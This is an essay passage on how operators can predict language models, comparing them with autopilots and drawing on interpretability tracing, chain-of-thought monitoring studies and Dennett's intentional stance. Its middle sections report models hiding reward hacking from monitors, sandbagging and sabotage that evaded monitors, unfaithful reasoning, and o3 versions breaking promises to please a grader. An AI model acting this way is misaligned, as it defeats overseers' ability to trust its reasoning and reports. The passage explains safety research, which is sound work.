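When the prompt was 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel routes. One estimated the size of the answer by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other dealt only with the last digits. One of its features acts like an entry in a memorised addition table, which says that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

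The same table entry was active in texts that did not look like arithmetic. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 should date from 1959 + 36 = 1995, which the model predicted. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the entry for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is better evidence than the graph because it comes from the original model, not the imitation. The researchers could not yet explain how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition, or how it finds the numbers to add.

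Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had reached 95. Its reply described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Schools teach this method, but when the researchers traced the answer to this version of the question, they found the same two routes as before instead. They suggest that the model learned to calculate as training adjusted its weights until the sums came out right, and separately learned to explain calculations by imitating explanations that people write.

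A reader can still use the model's explanation to confirm that 36 and 59 make 95. The explanation does not help predict the model's errors, because a method that combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit may fail on different sums than carrying would. A pilot who asks "why is it doing that?" needs the actual cause, but here the model gave a textbook justification instead.

Other self-reports may be more accurate. Anthropic's index of its interpretability research, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, lists an October 2025 study that found evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states. But accurate and inaccurate self-reports can sound equally confident, and a user without tracing tools has no direct way to tell them apart.

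### How far tracing reaches

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that tracing gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this share is hard to quantify, and it depends on what they found satisfying. The cases they published are successes, and they believe even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Some of the gaps in these graphs come from the method. The imitation network does not reproduce the original exactly, so each graph contains error terms that nobody can interpret. The researchers also copied the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves from one word to another, without explaining what produces them. A graph can therefore show that a piece of the prompt influenced the answer, but not why the model used it.

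Models also usually reach an answer by several routes at once. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model went from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered Sacramento. But the graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step rule describes only part of the procedure.

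One of the traces comes from medicine, where it could help doctors and hospitals see how a model arrives at its advice. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked the model which other symptom to check. It suggested disturbed vision. In the trace, pregnancy and high blood pressure activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the prompt had not mentioned. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about a loss of appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder.

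In another case, about a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model produced a sensible question about chest pain, but the trace did not show whether the model had compared possible diagnoses. Lindsey and colleagues warn that these were textbook cases and that their tools do not justify relying on a model's medical answers without an expert.

Tracing can also reveal things that a model's answers don't disclose. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit known flaws in an automated scoring system, and had penalised it for mentioning them. One flaw was that the system gave higher scores to poems that ended with an extra verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the scoring flaws that was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, but in only one when they presented the same texts outside a conversation. Suppressing this and related features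 cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48 to 12 per cent. The researchers already knew what the model had been trained not to mention, whereas someone auditing an ordinary commercial model would not know what to look for.

The estimate of a quarter dates from early 2025, so it does not measure what newer tools can do with newer models. Later statements from developers still describe a large gap. The introduction to Anthropic's index, which has entries up to November 2025, says of AI models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model released in September 2026, stresses the need for ways to audit a model that go beyond reading the reasoning it writes out. That need would be much less pressing if the company could already read the model's procedures from its weights.

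### What deployers and users can inspect

Few of the people who work with language models have access to anything like Anthropic's tracing tools. A developer such as OpenAI or Google trains the model. A deployer, such as a bank or hospital, builds it into a service for customers or employees by writing instructions and connecting it to databases and other software. Liao and Vaughan point out that the deployer often has only an online connection to the model, so it can send and receive text but cannot look inside.

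The details vary between products, but the usual arrangement looks like this:

| | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer's instructions to the model | Yes | Usually not |
| The user's requests and the model's answers | Usually | Yes |
| The model's written reasoning | Sometimes, often as a summary | Sometimes, often as a summary |
| Logs of the tools the model used | Yes, if the deployer keeps them | Partly |
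| The developer's system card | Yes | Yes |
| The weights | Only if the developer has released them | Only if the developer has released them |
| The training data | Rarely | Rarely |
| Instructions the developer adds | Usually not | Usually not |
| Which of several models handled a request | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Changes to the model | If the developer announces them | If someone passes the news on |

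Tool logs are probably the most dependable item on this list. When a model opens a file, searches a database or sends an email, conventional software carries out the action and can record it. The log shows what the system did and in what order, regardless of what the model later writes about it, but it does not show why.

The hidden items can cause the same problem as the autopilot's undisplayed reference altitude, where one entry by the pilot had two possible results. OpenAI trained Astra to be able to refuse more requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Another safeguard combines warning signs from several of a user's conversations, and the model applies stricter limits when a user is known or predicted to be under 18. Two people could therefore type the same question and get different answers because of stored information that neither can see. OpenAI has a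 reason to hide the flags, since people looking for dangerous help could use a visible flag to learn how to avoid it. But an ordinary user who gets an unexpected refusal can't tell whether the wording, the topic or a flag caused it.

Some of the variation arises because the software picks tokens partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same prompt on the same day. The deployer's service may also contain several models, along with filters and a search engine, and Liao and Vaughan note that changing any of these components can change how the whole service behaves.

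Developers also update models without giving details. OpenAI notes in its card for Astra that the figures for the earlier models it compares with Astra may come from later versions than those it first tested. A model's behaviour can therefore change while its name stays the same. *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), an article on The AI Downside, a website critical of AI, collects complaints that Google's Gemini app began to refuse harmless requests after an update in late August 2026. The release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". The complaints cannot establish what Google changed, and the people who made them could only guess from the refusals.

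If a deployer tests the service with 1,000 typical requests before opening it to the public and finds no bad answers, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, 1,000 requests would produce no bad answers one time in 20. With 100,000 requests a day, the service would give 300 bad answers every day. The calculation assumes that real requests resemble the test requests and that the model stays the same, and the deployer may not be able to confirm either.

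Deployers can avoid some of these problems by running their own copy of a model whose weights the developer has released. The copy changes only when they change it, and no outside company adds instructions or redirects requests. They can also use interpretability tools on it. They still have no written procedures to read, because the developer had none to release.

### System cards and measures of disclosure

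A deployer gets a system card, sometimes called a model card, instead of the flight crew manual an airline gets. In the card, the developer reports how it tested a new model and what safeguards it added. OpenAI's card for Astra contains results on harmful requests, attempts to trick the model, the treatment of teenagers and many other subjects. It has one general sentence on the training data, which mentions "diverse datasets" and filtering to reduce personal information.

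Liao and Vaughan distinguish functional understanding, knowing what a system can do, from mechanistic understanding, knowing how it does it. System cards mainly offer functional understanding. A pilot's manual also offers some mechanistic understanding, since it contains rules about when the system switches from one mode to another. Heymann and Degani's method for finding the smallest adequate manual starts from a list of a system's states and events. It can't be applied to a language model, because no developer can list the model's states and events in terms an operator could use.

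Cards also change after publication. OpenAI amended the Astra card on three dates in the month of its release. It corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had run the test with the wrong setting. It also removed a graph that it thought might confuse readers, and explained more fully that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not prove the model reliable elsewhere. It listed these changes at the top of the card. A hospital that read the health scores only on the first day would have relied on wrong numbers.

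Google had promised governments that it would publish its models' capabilities and limitations, but in April 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that the company had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a model card. A Google spokesperson replied that the model had been tested before release. By October 2026 Google's disclosures had grown a good deal, at least in length. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, with chapters on misuse, outside testing and the possible loss of human control.

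Researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models measure such disclosures in their Foundation Model Transparency Index. They award a developer one point for each item on a list that it has made public. In the December 2025 edition, the *Google Transparency Report* gives Google the point for web crawling because the company names the programs that collect pages and explains how website owners can keep them out. Another item covers the main sources of training data.

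This is a fair way to compare companies, and it gives them a reason to publish more. But the index measures how much a developer has disclosed, and a given disclosure may be of little use to an operator. Knowing the name of a crawler, for example, helps a newspaper keep its articles out of the training data but does not help a bank predict how the model will answer a customer. A developer could earn every point and still be unable to explain most of its model's answers, because companies earn points only for publishing what they know.

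### Whether written reasoning gives the real causes

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called chain of thought. This text looks like the readable procedure that the weights lack, and developers rely on it. OpenAI monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and its internal system can alert people who can stop the work.

A model's written reasoning differs from a cockpit display. An aircraft's software sets the mode label according to the mode the aircraft is actually in, and a mismatch between the two is a fault. Written reasoning comes from the same network as the answer, and nothing in the network's construction forces the text to match the computation. The text does have some influence, because the model processes what it has written so far before it produces the next token. It may need these intermediate steps to solve a long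 problem, but on an easy one it can write reasoning that played no part in the result.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by five, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote down a cosine of 0.8, as if it had calculated it. (With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755.) According to the researchers' trace of its internal computation, the model had started from the suggested 4 and divided by five. When they suggested other answers, the written steps led to those instead. On a problem the model could solve, the square root of 64, it reached 8 whatever they suggested.

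A user who read only the written steps would have seen a calculation that agreed with their own answer and might have taken it for an independent check. The researchers designed the problem to produce this effect, so the result does not show how often models reason backwards in ordinary use.

Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Developers reward a model for good solutions during training, but models sometimes find shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes its tests because it contains the expected answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google had a penalty for such shortcuts and, in one training run, accidentally applied it to the model's written reasoning.

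Cheng (2026), in a series of forum posts titled *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

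If the signs in the solutions are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned in the reasoning roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. Someone who monitored only the wording of the reasoning would have seen an improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

The run was small and did not contribute to any product, so the exact percentages may not apply to commercial models. In a similar Google run without the penalty on reasoning, shortcuts continued to be mentioned in the model's reasoning about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. Monitoring is worth having because nearly nine in ten shortcuts were mentioned in the reasoning before the penalty took effect, and almost two thirds still were at the end.

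OpenAI has found that its model Astra is better able than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to control what appears in its written reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage that the company's internal monitors missed.

In these tests, people instructed the model to hide. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. The company also found no sign of secret messages concealed in innocent-looking text. It concludes that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is plausible, since a model that has to write out the steps to solve a hard problem must leave at least some of them visible.

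That limit may change as models improve. In the essay that Kahn reports on, Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on written reasoning is "progressively diminishing", and that models can now complete some complex, multi-step tasks without writing any reasoning. Part of the dispute about the cause concerns the design of Astra, which, according to Fortune (2026), uses a technique called recurrent depth. This technique passes the numbers through the same layers several times before the model produces a token. As a result, Fortune reports, part of the reasoning no longer appears in ordinary language, which alarmed safety researchers. Pachocki and several colleagues responded that OpenAI had limited its use of the technique.

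Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, thinks the technique is less unusual than the alarm suggests. He argues that reusing layers does not remove any written reasoning, and that ordinary layers also calculate in numbers nobody can read as text. A model that calculates more for each token may simply need to write fewer intermediate steps, and making the model larger would have the same effect. He seems right about the mechanism, but this gives operators little reassurance. If any increase in a model's capacity can move work out of the text, written reasoning may reveal less with each new version, whichever design the developer chooses.

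Developers can measure this decline only if they have a test for it. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could control its written reasoning better than any of the models available in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test that revealed this ability did not yet exist.

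## Predicting a machine from its goals and beliefs

Most people who use a language model cannot look at its weights, and would learn little from them if they could. They still predict its behavior, often by asking what it is trying to do. Pilots talk about automation similarly, saying that the autopilot "wants" 8,000 feet or "thinks" it is on the glideslope. Such descriptions yield predictions that can be right or wrong, even if they are only figures of speech.

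### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asked how someone playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. He described three strategies, which he called stances:

- From the physical stance, the player starts with the machine's actual physical state and uses the laws of nature to trace the effects of a typed move until a reply comes out.
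- From the design stance, the player follows the program, or some other account of what each part is for, and assumes that every part works.
- From the intentional stance, the player ascribes goals and information to the computer, works out the most reasonable move for something with those goals and that information, and expects the computer to make it.

The physical stance would work in principle, but a computer has too many physical variables for anyone to track, so people use it only for simple cases, such as predicting that a flooded computer will not work. The design stance takes much less effort but fails when a part breaks. By 1971, according to Dennett, the best chess computers had become too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design. The designers had the program, but they would have had to do the whole calculation themselves to work out the computer's reply.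 An opponent's best hope was to work out the computer's best move and assume that it would play it.

Dennett described predictions of a chess computer's moves, based on its goals and beliefs, as "very precarious". They depend on what the computer is trying to achieve and what information it has, including any misinformation. They fail if the program has a weakness, if several moves are equally good, or if the human player is not good enough to find the best move. A beginner can confidently predict that a strong program will win, but can predict hardly any of its moves.

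He considered the choice of stance a practical one and did not claim that the computer really has beliefs. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing it.

Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, discusses AlphaGo, the program that played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Lee could not predict AlphaGo's moves from how it worked, so he had to ask what a rational opponent would do. He was right about its goal, but one of its moves still surprised him because it looked irrational.

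### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had a different reason for using mental terms. He argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that they can be the shortest way to state what someone knows about a machine whose full state they do not know. This applies even to a person who has the complete program, because the program does not show the machine's state at a given moment.

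He listed several other reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program whose code is available. Simulating the program might be a billion times too slow. A general statement about its beliefs may cover cases that no finite number of simulations could. Beliefs and goals are often easier to understand than the code and closer to what the designer had in mind, which makes faults easier to find. They can also be the clearest way to state how two programs differ.

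In one of his examples, a user of a shared computer complains that it will not run his program. Perhaps the system believes that he does not want to run the program, that it has just run the program, or that he has used up his quota. A technician can test each of these ideas with little knowledge of the system's internal workings. The same shorthand would have helped the airline crew who left an old cruise altitude in the FMS, because "It still thinks we're cruising at 31,000" describes their problem.

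McCarthy's best-known example is a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too hot, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He admits that nobody needs these terms to understand a thermostat, and chose it because it is simple enough to show what ascribing beliefs and goals involves. The description does have the advantage of fitting many thermostats with different mechanisms.

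When the upstairs of his house became too hot, McCarthy considered two explanations. The upstairs thermostat might mistakenly believe that the rooms were too cold, or the furnace thermostat might mistakenly believe that the water was too cold. Both explanations were wrong. A plumber discovered that a controller had tried to turn off the hot water, but the valve was stuck. Thinking in terms of beliefs had given McCarthy two sensible things to check, but the fault was in the valve, which has no beliefs even on his broad account of belief.

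### Is there no other workable way?

These two arguments may suggest a stronger claim, that an operator who has neither the physics nor the program of a complex machine can predict it only from goals and beliefs. The argument would go like this:

1. An operator has to predict what the machine will do.
2. There are only three ways to predict a machine: from its physics, from its design, or from goals and beliefs ascribed to it.
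3. The operator cannot predict from physics, because the operator does not know the machine's physical state and could not do the calculation anyway.
4. The operator cannot predict from design, because the operator does not know the program.
5. Therefore the operator has to predict from goals and beliefs.

Dennett made the more limited recommendation to use the intentional stance when there is reason to think a system is well designed and the physical and design stances look impractical.

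The argument is valid, but premise 4 is false for most operators. A person can know much about a machine's design without knowing its program. Dennett himself notes that the design stance works at several levels of detail, from transistors up to large parts that generate and test strategies. A manual that explains what each mode does gives design knowledge at a coarse level. The driver with the four-state model of a gearbox can predict every gear change without seeing engineering drawings or attributing goals to the gearbox.

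Practised operators also rely on regularities they have learned. Sarter and Woods saw trainees learn "recipes" that let a pilot predict what certain button presses will do without knowing the rule behind them or ascribing a goal to anything. If this is a separate way of predicting, premise 2 is false. Dennett would probably call it a rough version of the design stance, since he says the same about predicting people from their observed patterns of response. If it is, it gives another reason to reject premise 4.

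When a machine breaks down, an operator usually has to go back to reasoning from its design or physics, as the stuck valve shows. A bad sensor is a partial exception, because the intentional stance allows for false beliefs. "It believes the nose is too high and wants it lower" would have predicted what MCAS did on the Lion Air flight, including pushing the nose down again after each correction. But the pilots would have needed design knowledge to reason this way. They would have had to know that MCAS existed to make the prediction, and which sensor it relied on to realise that the "belief" was false.

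When operators don't know enough about a machine's design to predict what it will do, but can identify a goal it is good at pursuing, the best method is often to predict it from that goal. This is true of strong chess programs, but less true of autopilots, which have written rules that pilots can learn. Language models are somewhere in between, because nobody wrote their procedures, but regular users learn from experience which requests tend to go wrong.

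### "It wants 8,000 feet"

Predicting an autopilot's behavior from its goals can fail when a pilot climbing through 9,000 feet enters a new target of 8,000. If the autopilot's goal is 8,000 feet and it has the correct current altitude, it should descend. In practice, it may descend or keep climbing, depending on a reference altitude that isn't displayed.

Someone could defend ascribing goals and beliefs to the autopilot by saying afterwards that it had not noticed the new target, or that it really wanted to climb. Either explanation fits what happened, but neither helps the pilot predict it, because the cockpit looks the same in both cases. The pilot's mistake is to assume that the number in the target window is always the autopilot's goal.

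The crash of Asiana flight 214 involved a similar mistake about speed. The table compares these cases with others in which predicting a machine from its goals works or fails.

| What the operator supposes | What this predicts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| In an ordinary climb, the autopilot wants 12,000 feet | It levels off at 12,000 | It does |
| At 9,000 feet, the autopilot wants the new target of 8,000 | It descends | It may keep climbing |
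| The autothrottle wants the selected speed | It adds thrust when the aircraft gets too slow | It does not do so in HOLD mode |
| MCAS believes the nose is too high and wants it lower | It pushes the nose down again after each correction | It does |
| The thermostat believes the room is too hot and wants it cooler | The hot water stops | It does not stop if the valve is stuck |

Judging from these cases, predicting a machine from its goal seems to work when the machine is pursuing that goal in its present mode, the operator knows what information it is acting on, the machine can carry out the predicted action, and the goal leaves only a few sensible options. Chess suits the method unusually well because a chess computer always has the same overall goal and both players can see the whole board. An airliner's automation, by contrast, changes its targets with its mode and uses some values that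 pilots cannot see.

Mental terms can also lead people to expect too much of a machine. Bridewell points out that we expect people who intend to do something to notice obstacles and look for a way round them. A driver who finds the usual road closed, for example, will take another. But if a pilot forgets to select a lower altitude, an FMS that "wants" to descend will not ask for one, though a human colleague would. Bridewell's remedy is to build software with states that function more like human intentions, such as by keeping to a plan and monitoring progress.

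### Mistakes that a rational agent would not make

Someone who takes the intentional stance assumes that a system will do what is reasonable. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, objects that people do not understand one another this way. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer two cents too little in change, the customer assumes that he is not yet good at sums, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. An ideally rational agent could not be bad at sums, so a theory based on such agents cannot give this explanation.

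An ideally rational agent would also believe everything that follows from its other beliefs. Stich imagines a safety engineer, Oscar, whose data implied that an explosion was likely, but showing this required a theorem that nobody proved until six months after the accident. Nobody would say that Oscar believed an explosion was coming. A pilot can wrongly assume that an FMS has worked out everything its data imply. An FMS that gives no warning of an altitude restriction it can no longer meet may have all the information it needs but not have calculated that it will miss the restriction, or it may have no means of reporting this.

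Stich finds two possible replies in Dennett's writings. The first, which he calls the hard line, is that people drop the intentional stance when someone behaves irrationally, and predict from design instead. This seems wrong about the lemonade stand, since the customer still thinks about what the boy believes and wants. The second, the soft line, starts with an ideal agent and adds known weaknesses, such as a poor memory. Dennett had doubts about this too, and compared it to a rule of chess that permits a certain number of illegal moves. In a later passage that Stich quotes, Dennett accepted that people correct their predictions from experience, but insisted that these corrections rest on an assumption of rationality.

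The soft line is the better reply, and operators can use it. A pilot might say that the autopilot wants the selected altitude but sometimes ignores a new one while levelling off. But each such correction is knowledge of the machine's design. Dennett noted in 1971 that as the known imperfections accumulate, a person predicting the machine's behaviour ends up working from its design.

Stich thinks that people make sense of others by comparing them with themselves, not with an ideal, so they can understand familiar mistakes but not very strange ones. If he is right, people may be unable to make sense of some of the mistakes language models make. Claude 3.5 Haiku's way of adding suggests that these mistakes may be unlike a person's.

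Stich also doubts that beliefs are merely a convenience for prediction. If Martians controlled some "people" by radio, these people's behaviour could be as predictable as anyone else's, but we would not say that they had beliefs of their own. An operator usually does not need to decide whether a machine really believes anything, because the prediction is the same either way.

### Two meanings of "design"

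Other critics find the design stance ambiguous. Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, show that Dennett sometimes treats a part's function as whatever purpose it serves, and sometimes as what its designer meant it to do. A person can predict that an old iron will work as a doorstop without considering its maker's intentions, but predicting a chess computer's behavior from what its programmers were trying to build involves ascribing goals and beliefs to the programmers.

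Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Matthew Ratcliffe argues that the design stance depends on the intentional stance, because there is no design without a designer. Ruth Millikan argues that the intentional stance depends on the design stance, because if an organism had come to behave rationally by pure accident, it would be foolish to expect it to continue doing so.

Vermaas and colleagues reply that there are two design stances, one that refers to a designer's intentions and one that does not, and that people need both. They cite a dispute over some Babylonian vessels containing iron and copper. The vessels might have been batteries, judging by what they could do, or containers for sacred scrolls, if their makers believed the metals would protect the scrolls from divine terror. The distinction also helps with Millikan's argument, which needs only the second stance.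 Vermaas and colleagues concede that it does not answer Lynne Rudder Baker, who asks how a thing can malfunction unless somebody intended it to work in a certain way.

Pilots need to know both what a system was designed to do and how it works. A pilot who knew only what Boeing intended MCAS to do would not have expected how it behaved when a sensor was faulty. When a manual is unclear, though, pilots can often guess what a button does by asking what the engineers probably wanted it to do. This is safer than ascribing goals to the machine, because the engineers certainly have goals.

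### Agent or device?

Researchers have tried to make the choice between stances more exact. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description of the same behaviour. A device description gives a rule that connects inputs with outputs, while an agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system mostly does what serves it. If an observer initially considers the two equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

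P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

The more probable a description makes the observed behaviour, the more credit it receives.

They tested this on an object moving around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The object could be described as a device that chose each move based on its last move and what was directly in front of it, or as an agent heading for one of the balloons with occasional mistakes. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was favoured by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent description was favoured by about 940 to one. The agent description was also favoured when the object took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the route was hard to explain in any other way.

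The rule "turn right at a wall" explained the path of an object moving along the walls better than any of the four goals did, although an observer might say that the object "wants to avoid walls". On another path, the object headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The agent description explained this path better only if the observer allowed for a change of goal, and otherwise the device description did. The result therefore depends partly on which goals and rules the observer considers.

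Orseau and colleagues also discuss the thermostat, a borderline case because the goal "keep the room near this temperature" is about as simple as the rule "if it is too cold, start heating". A neural network that plays Go is at the other extreme, because describing it as a device takes a long list of weights, while describing it as an agent takes only the goal of winning.

### One behaviour, many possible goals

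Even when a machine is best described as an agent, more than one such description may fit. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) sets out a way to check whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with interpreting it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, but an operator usually cannot see those dynamics. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) asked what outward behaviour alone can show.

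One way to ascribe goals and beliefs to a machine starts with a hypothetical theorist who knows far more than any operator: how likely each of the system's responses is after every possible sequence of inputs. The theorist makes up an environment, which represents what the system believes, and defines success in it, which represents what the system wants. The theorist may ascribe those beliefs and goals to the system if no other behaviour would have a better chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

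Every system has at least one permissible ascription of goals and beliefs. If the ascribed goal is impossible to achieve, all behaviours are equally good, so the system's actual behaviour is trivially one of the best. There are generally many other permissible ascriptions, some less trivial. A thermostat that turns the heating on when its thermometer reads below 20 degrees can be described as wanting the room at 20 and believing the thermometer, or as wanting the room at 22 and believing that the thermometer reads two degrees low. It would behave identically in either case, so watching it for longer would not distinguish between the two descriptions.

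The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025). It also shows that a behaviour can be the only best one for some goal and environment if and only if it involves no randomness. If a system does best by choosing randomly between two actions, it would do just as well by always choosing one of them. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so no goal of this kind could determine exactly what they write. Systems with limited memory can be exceptions, because choosing at random may work better than any fixed rule their memory allows them to follow.

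If an ascription fits a system now, the same ascription with updated beliefs will fit it after the next input. The update follows the usual rule for learning from evidence, but it also assumes that the system has not yet succeeded. Only one success counts, so if the system has already succeeded, its next action makes no difference and it may as well act as if it had not.

McCarthy expected few such ambiguities in practice. He compared ascribing beliefs to solving a coded message, where two different solutions almost never fit unless the message is very short. The two views are compatible, because McCarthy also wanted ascriptions to be simple and consistent. He would presumably reject the ascription in which the thermostat distrusts its thermometer, since it adds a belief that explains nothing. But he would then be choosing between the two ascriptions by their simplicity, not by the thermostat's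 behaviour. When two ascriptions both fit and are about equally simple, his criteria give no basis for choosing between them, and training a language model can produce this situation.

### Changing a model's beliefs to find its goals

When an automated grader scores answers during training, a model that tries to do what its users and developers want will often score well, and so will a model that tries to get high scores. As long as the grader rewards what people want, both models behave the same way.

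Dennett described the underlying difficulty with the example of a man standing under a tree. This is evidence that he believes it is raining, but only if he wants to stay dry, and evidence of that desire depends in turn on what he believes. One way out would be to change the man's belief and see what he does. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did something like this with language models:

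1. They took two copies of a model and wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, for each.
2. They trained one copy on documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared the code they wrote.

One of the style choices was between two ways of building a list in the Python language, a compact "comprehension" and a longer loop. The measure was

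gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops) − (rate when the preferences are reversed).

A positive gap means the model favours what the grader rewards over what users want. If the documents had mentioned only the grader, the result would have been ambiguous, because a model might assume that users want whatever the grader rewards. The documents also never described how AI models behave, because a model might have copied the behaviour described.

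Højmark and colleagues tested the method by training versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. The version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points when the grader and users disagreed. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader instead. The researchers think its training had not fully worked, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader. Even so, the method can miss a preference, or at least a weak one.

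They also tried it on two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on programming tests. After this training, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents did not mention the ways the models had learned to cheat, so the change seems to reflect a more general interest in what the grader rewards.

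The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to make the model more capable and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. Their choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that the later versions had just become better at absorbing the documents.

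Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of coding style. They had a model promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then gave it a task it could complete only with that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

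| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The 9 per cent is less reassuring than it looks, because in that condition the leadership wanted the task finished. The late version kept its promise when the grader rewarded honesty and usually broke it when the grader did not, so its honesty depended largely on what it believed about the grader. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports for a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

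This evidence comes from a single training run, and the researchers tested saved versions of the model that had no safety training, mostly on short tasks. They had to adjust the documents and the training many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model would not prove that it ignores the grader. They also assume that the extra training changed only the beliefs they were targeting. The difference between the early and late versions is more convincing than any single percentage, because a flaw in the documents would probably have affected both versions.

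The experiment is consistent with the result that many goals can fit one behaviour. McGregor and colleagues consider a system with fixed responses, whereas Højmark and colleagues altered the model and compared the copies. This gave them evidence that a user watching an unaltered model would not have. A company that uses a model over the internet usually cannot retrain it this way, but it can allow for both possible goals. Wanting to help the user and wanting a high score would lead to the same answer to most requests, but they may lead to different answers when a programmer asks for code that works and the model can more easily write code that only passes the tests.

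Describing the grader's preferences in a prompt is a much weaker test. When the researchers gave models such instructions, some recognised the conflict as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, chose the style the user wanted after reasoning that it was being tested, so its choice revealed little about what it would do if it didn't think it was being tested.

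## Whether better displays, explanations and training help

Predicting what a machine will do from its goals works poorly when the problem is in its mechanism, such as a stuck valve or an autothrottle mode that ignores airspeed. Airlines, manufacturers and AI developers can try to give operators more knowledge of the mechanism through training, displays, or explanations that the system produces as it runs.

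Better displays, explanations and training may make operators feel that they understand the system, help them predict what it will do, or help them notice when it is wrong, but success at one does not guarantee the others. A pilot who feels at ease with vertical navigation (VNAV) may misjudge where the descent will start. Another may predict every normal descent correctly but fail to notice when a bad sensor has disrupted one.

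### Learning a control panel with and without a diagram

Operators may not benefit from knowing how a machine works. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, pointed out that almost anyone can place an overseas telephone call, though very few people know how the telephone system works. Psychologists had also tried explaining to learners how text editors work, and had almost always found no benefit.

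Kieras and Bovair built a panel with a power switch, a selector knob, two buttons and four lights, and asked people to make one of the lights flash. Twenty people learned ten procedures by rote, two for normal operation and eight for faults. Another twenty first studied a diagram and a story in which the panel fired the phasers, or ray guns, of the starship *Enterprise* from *Star Trek*. Power flowed from the ship through a booster into two accumulators, and the knob selected which accumulator would supply the phasers. This group then learned the same procedures by rote.

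| | With the diagram | By rote |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct responses over three tests | 80% | 67% |
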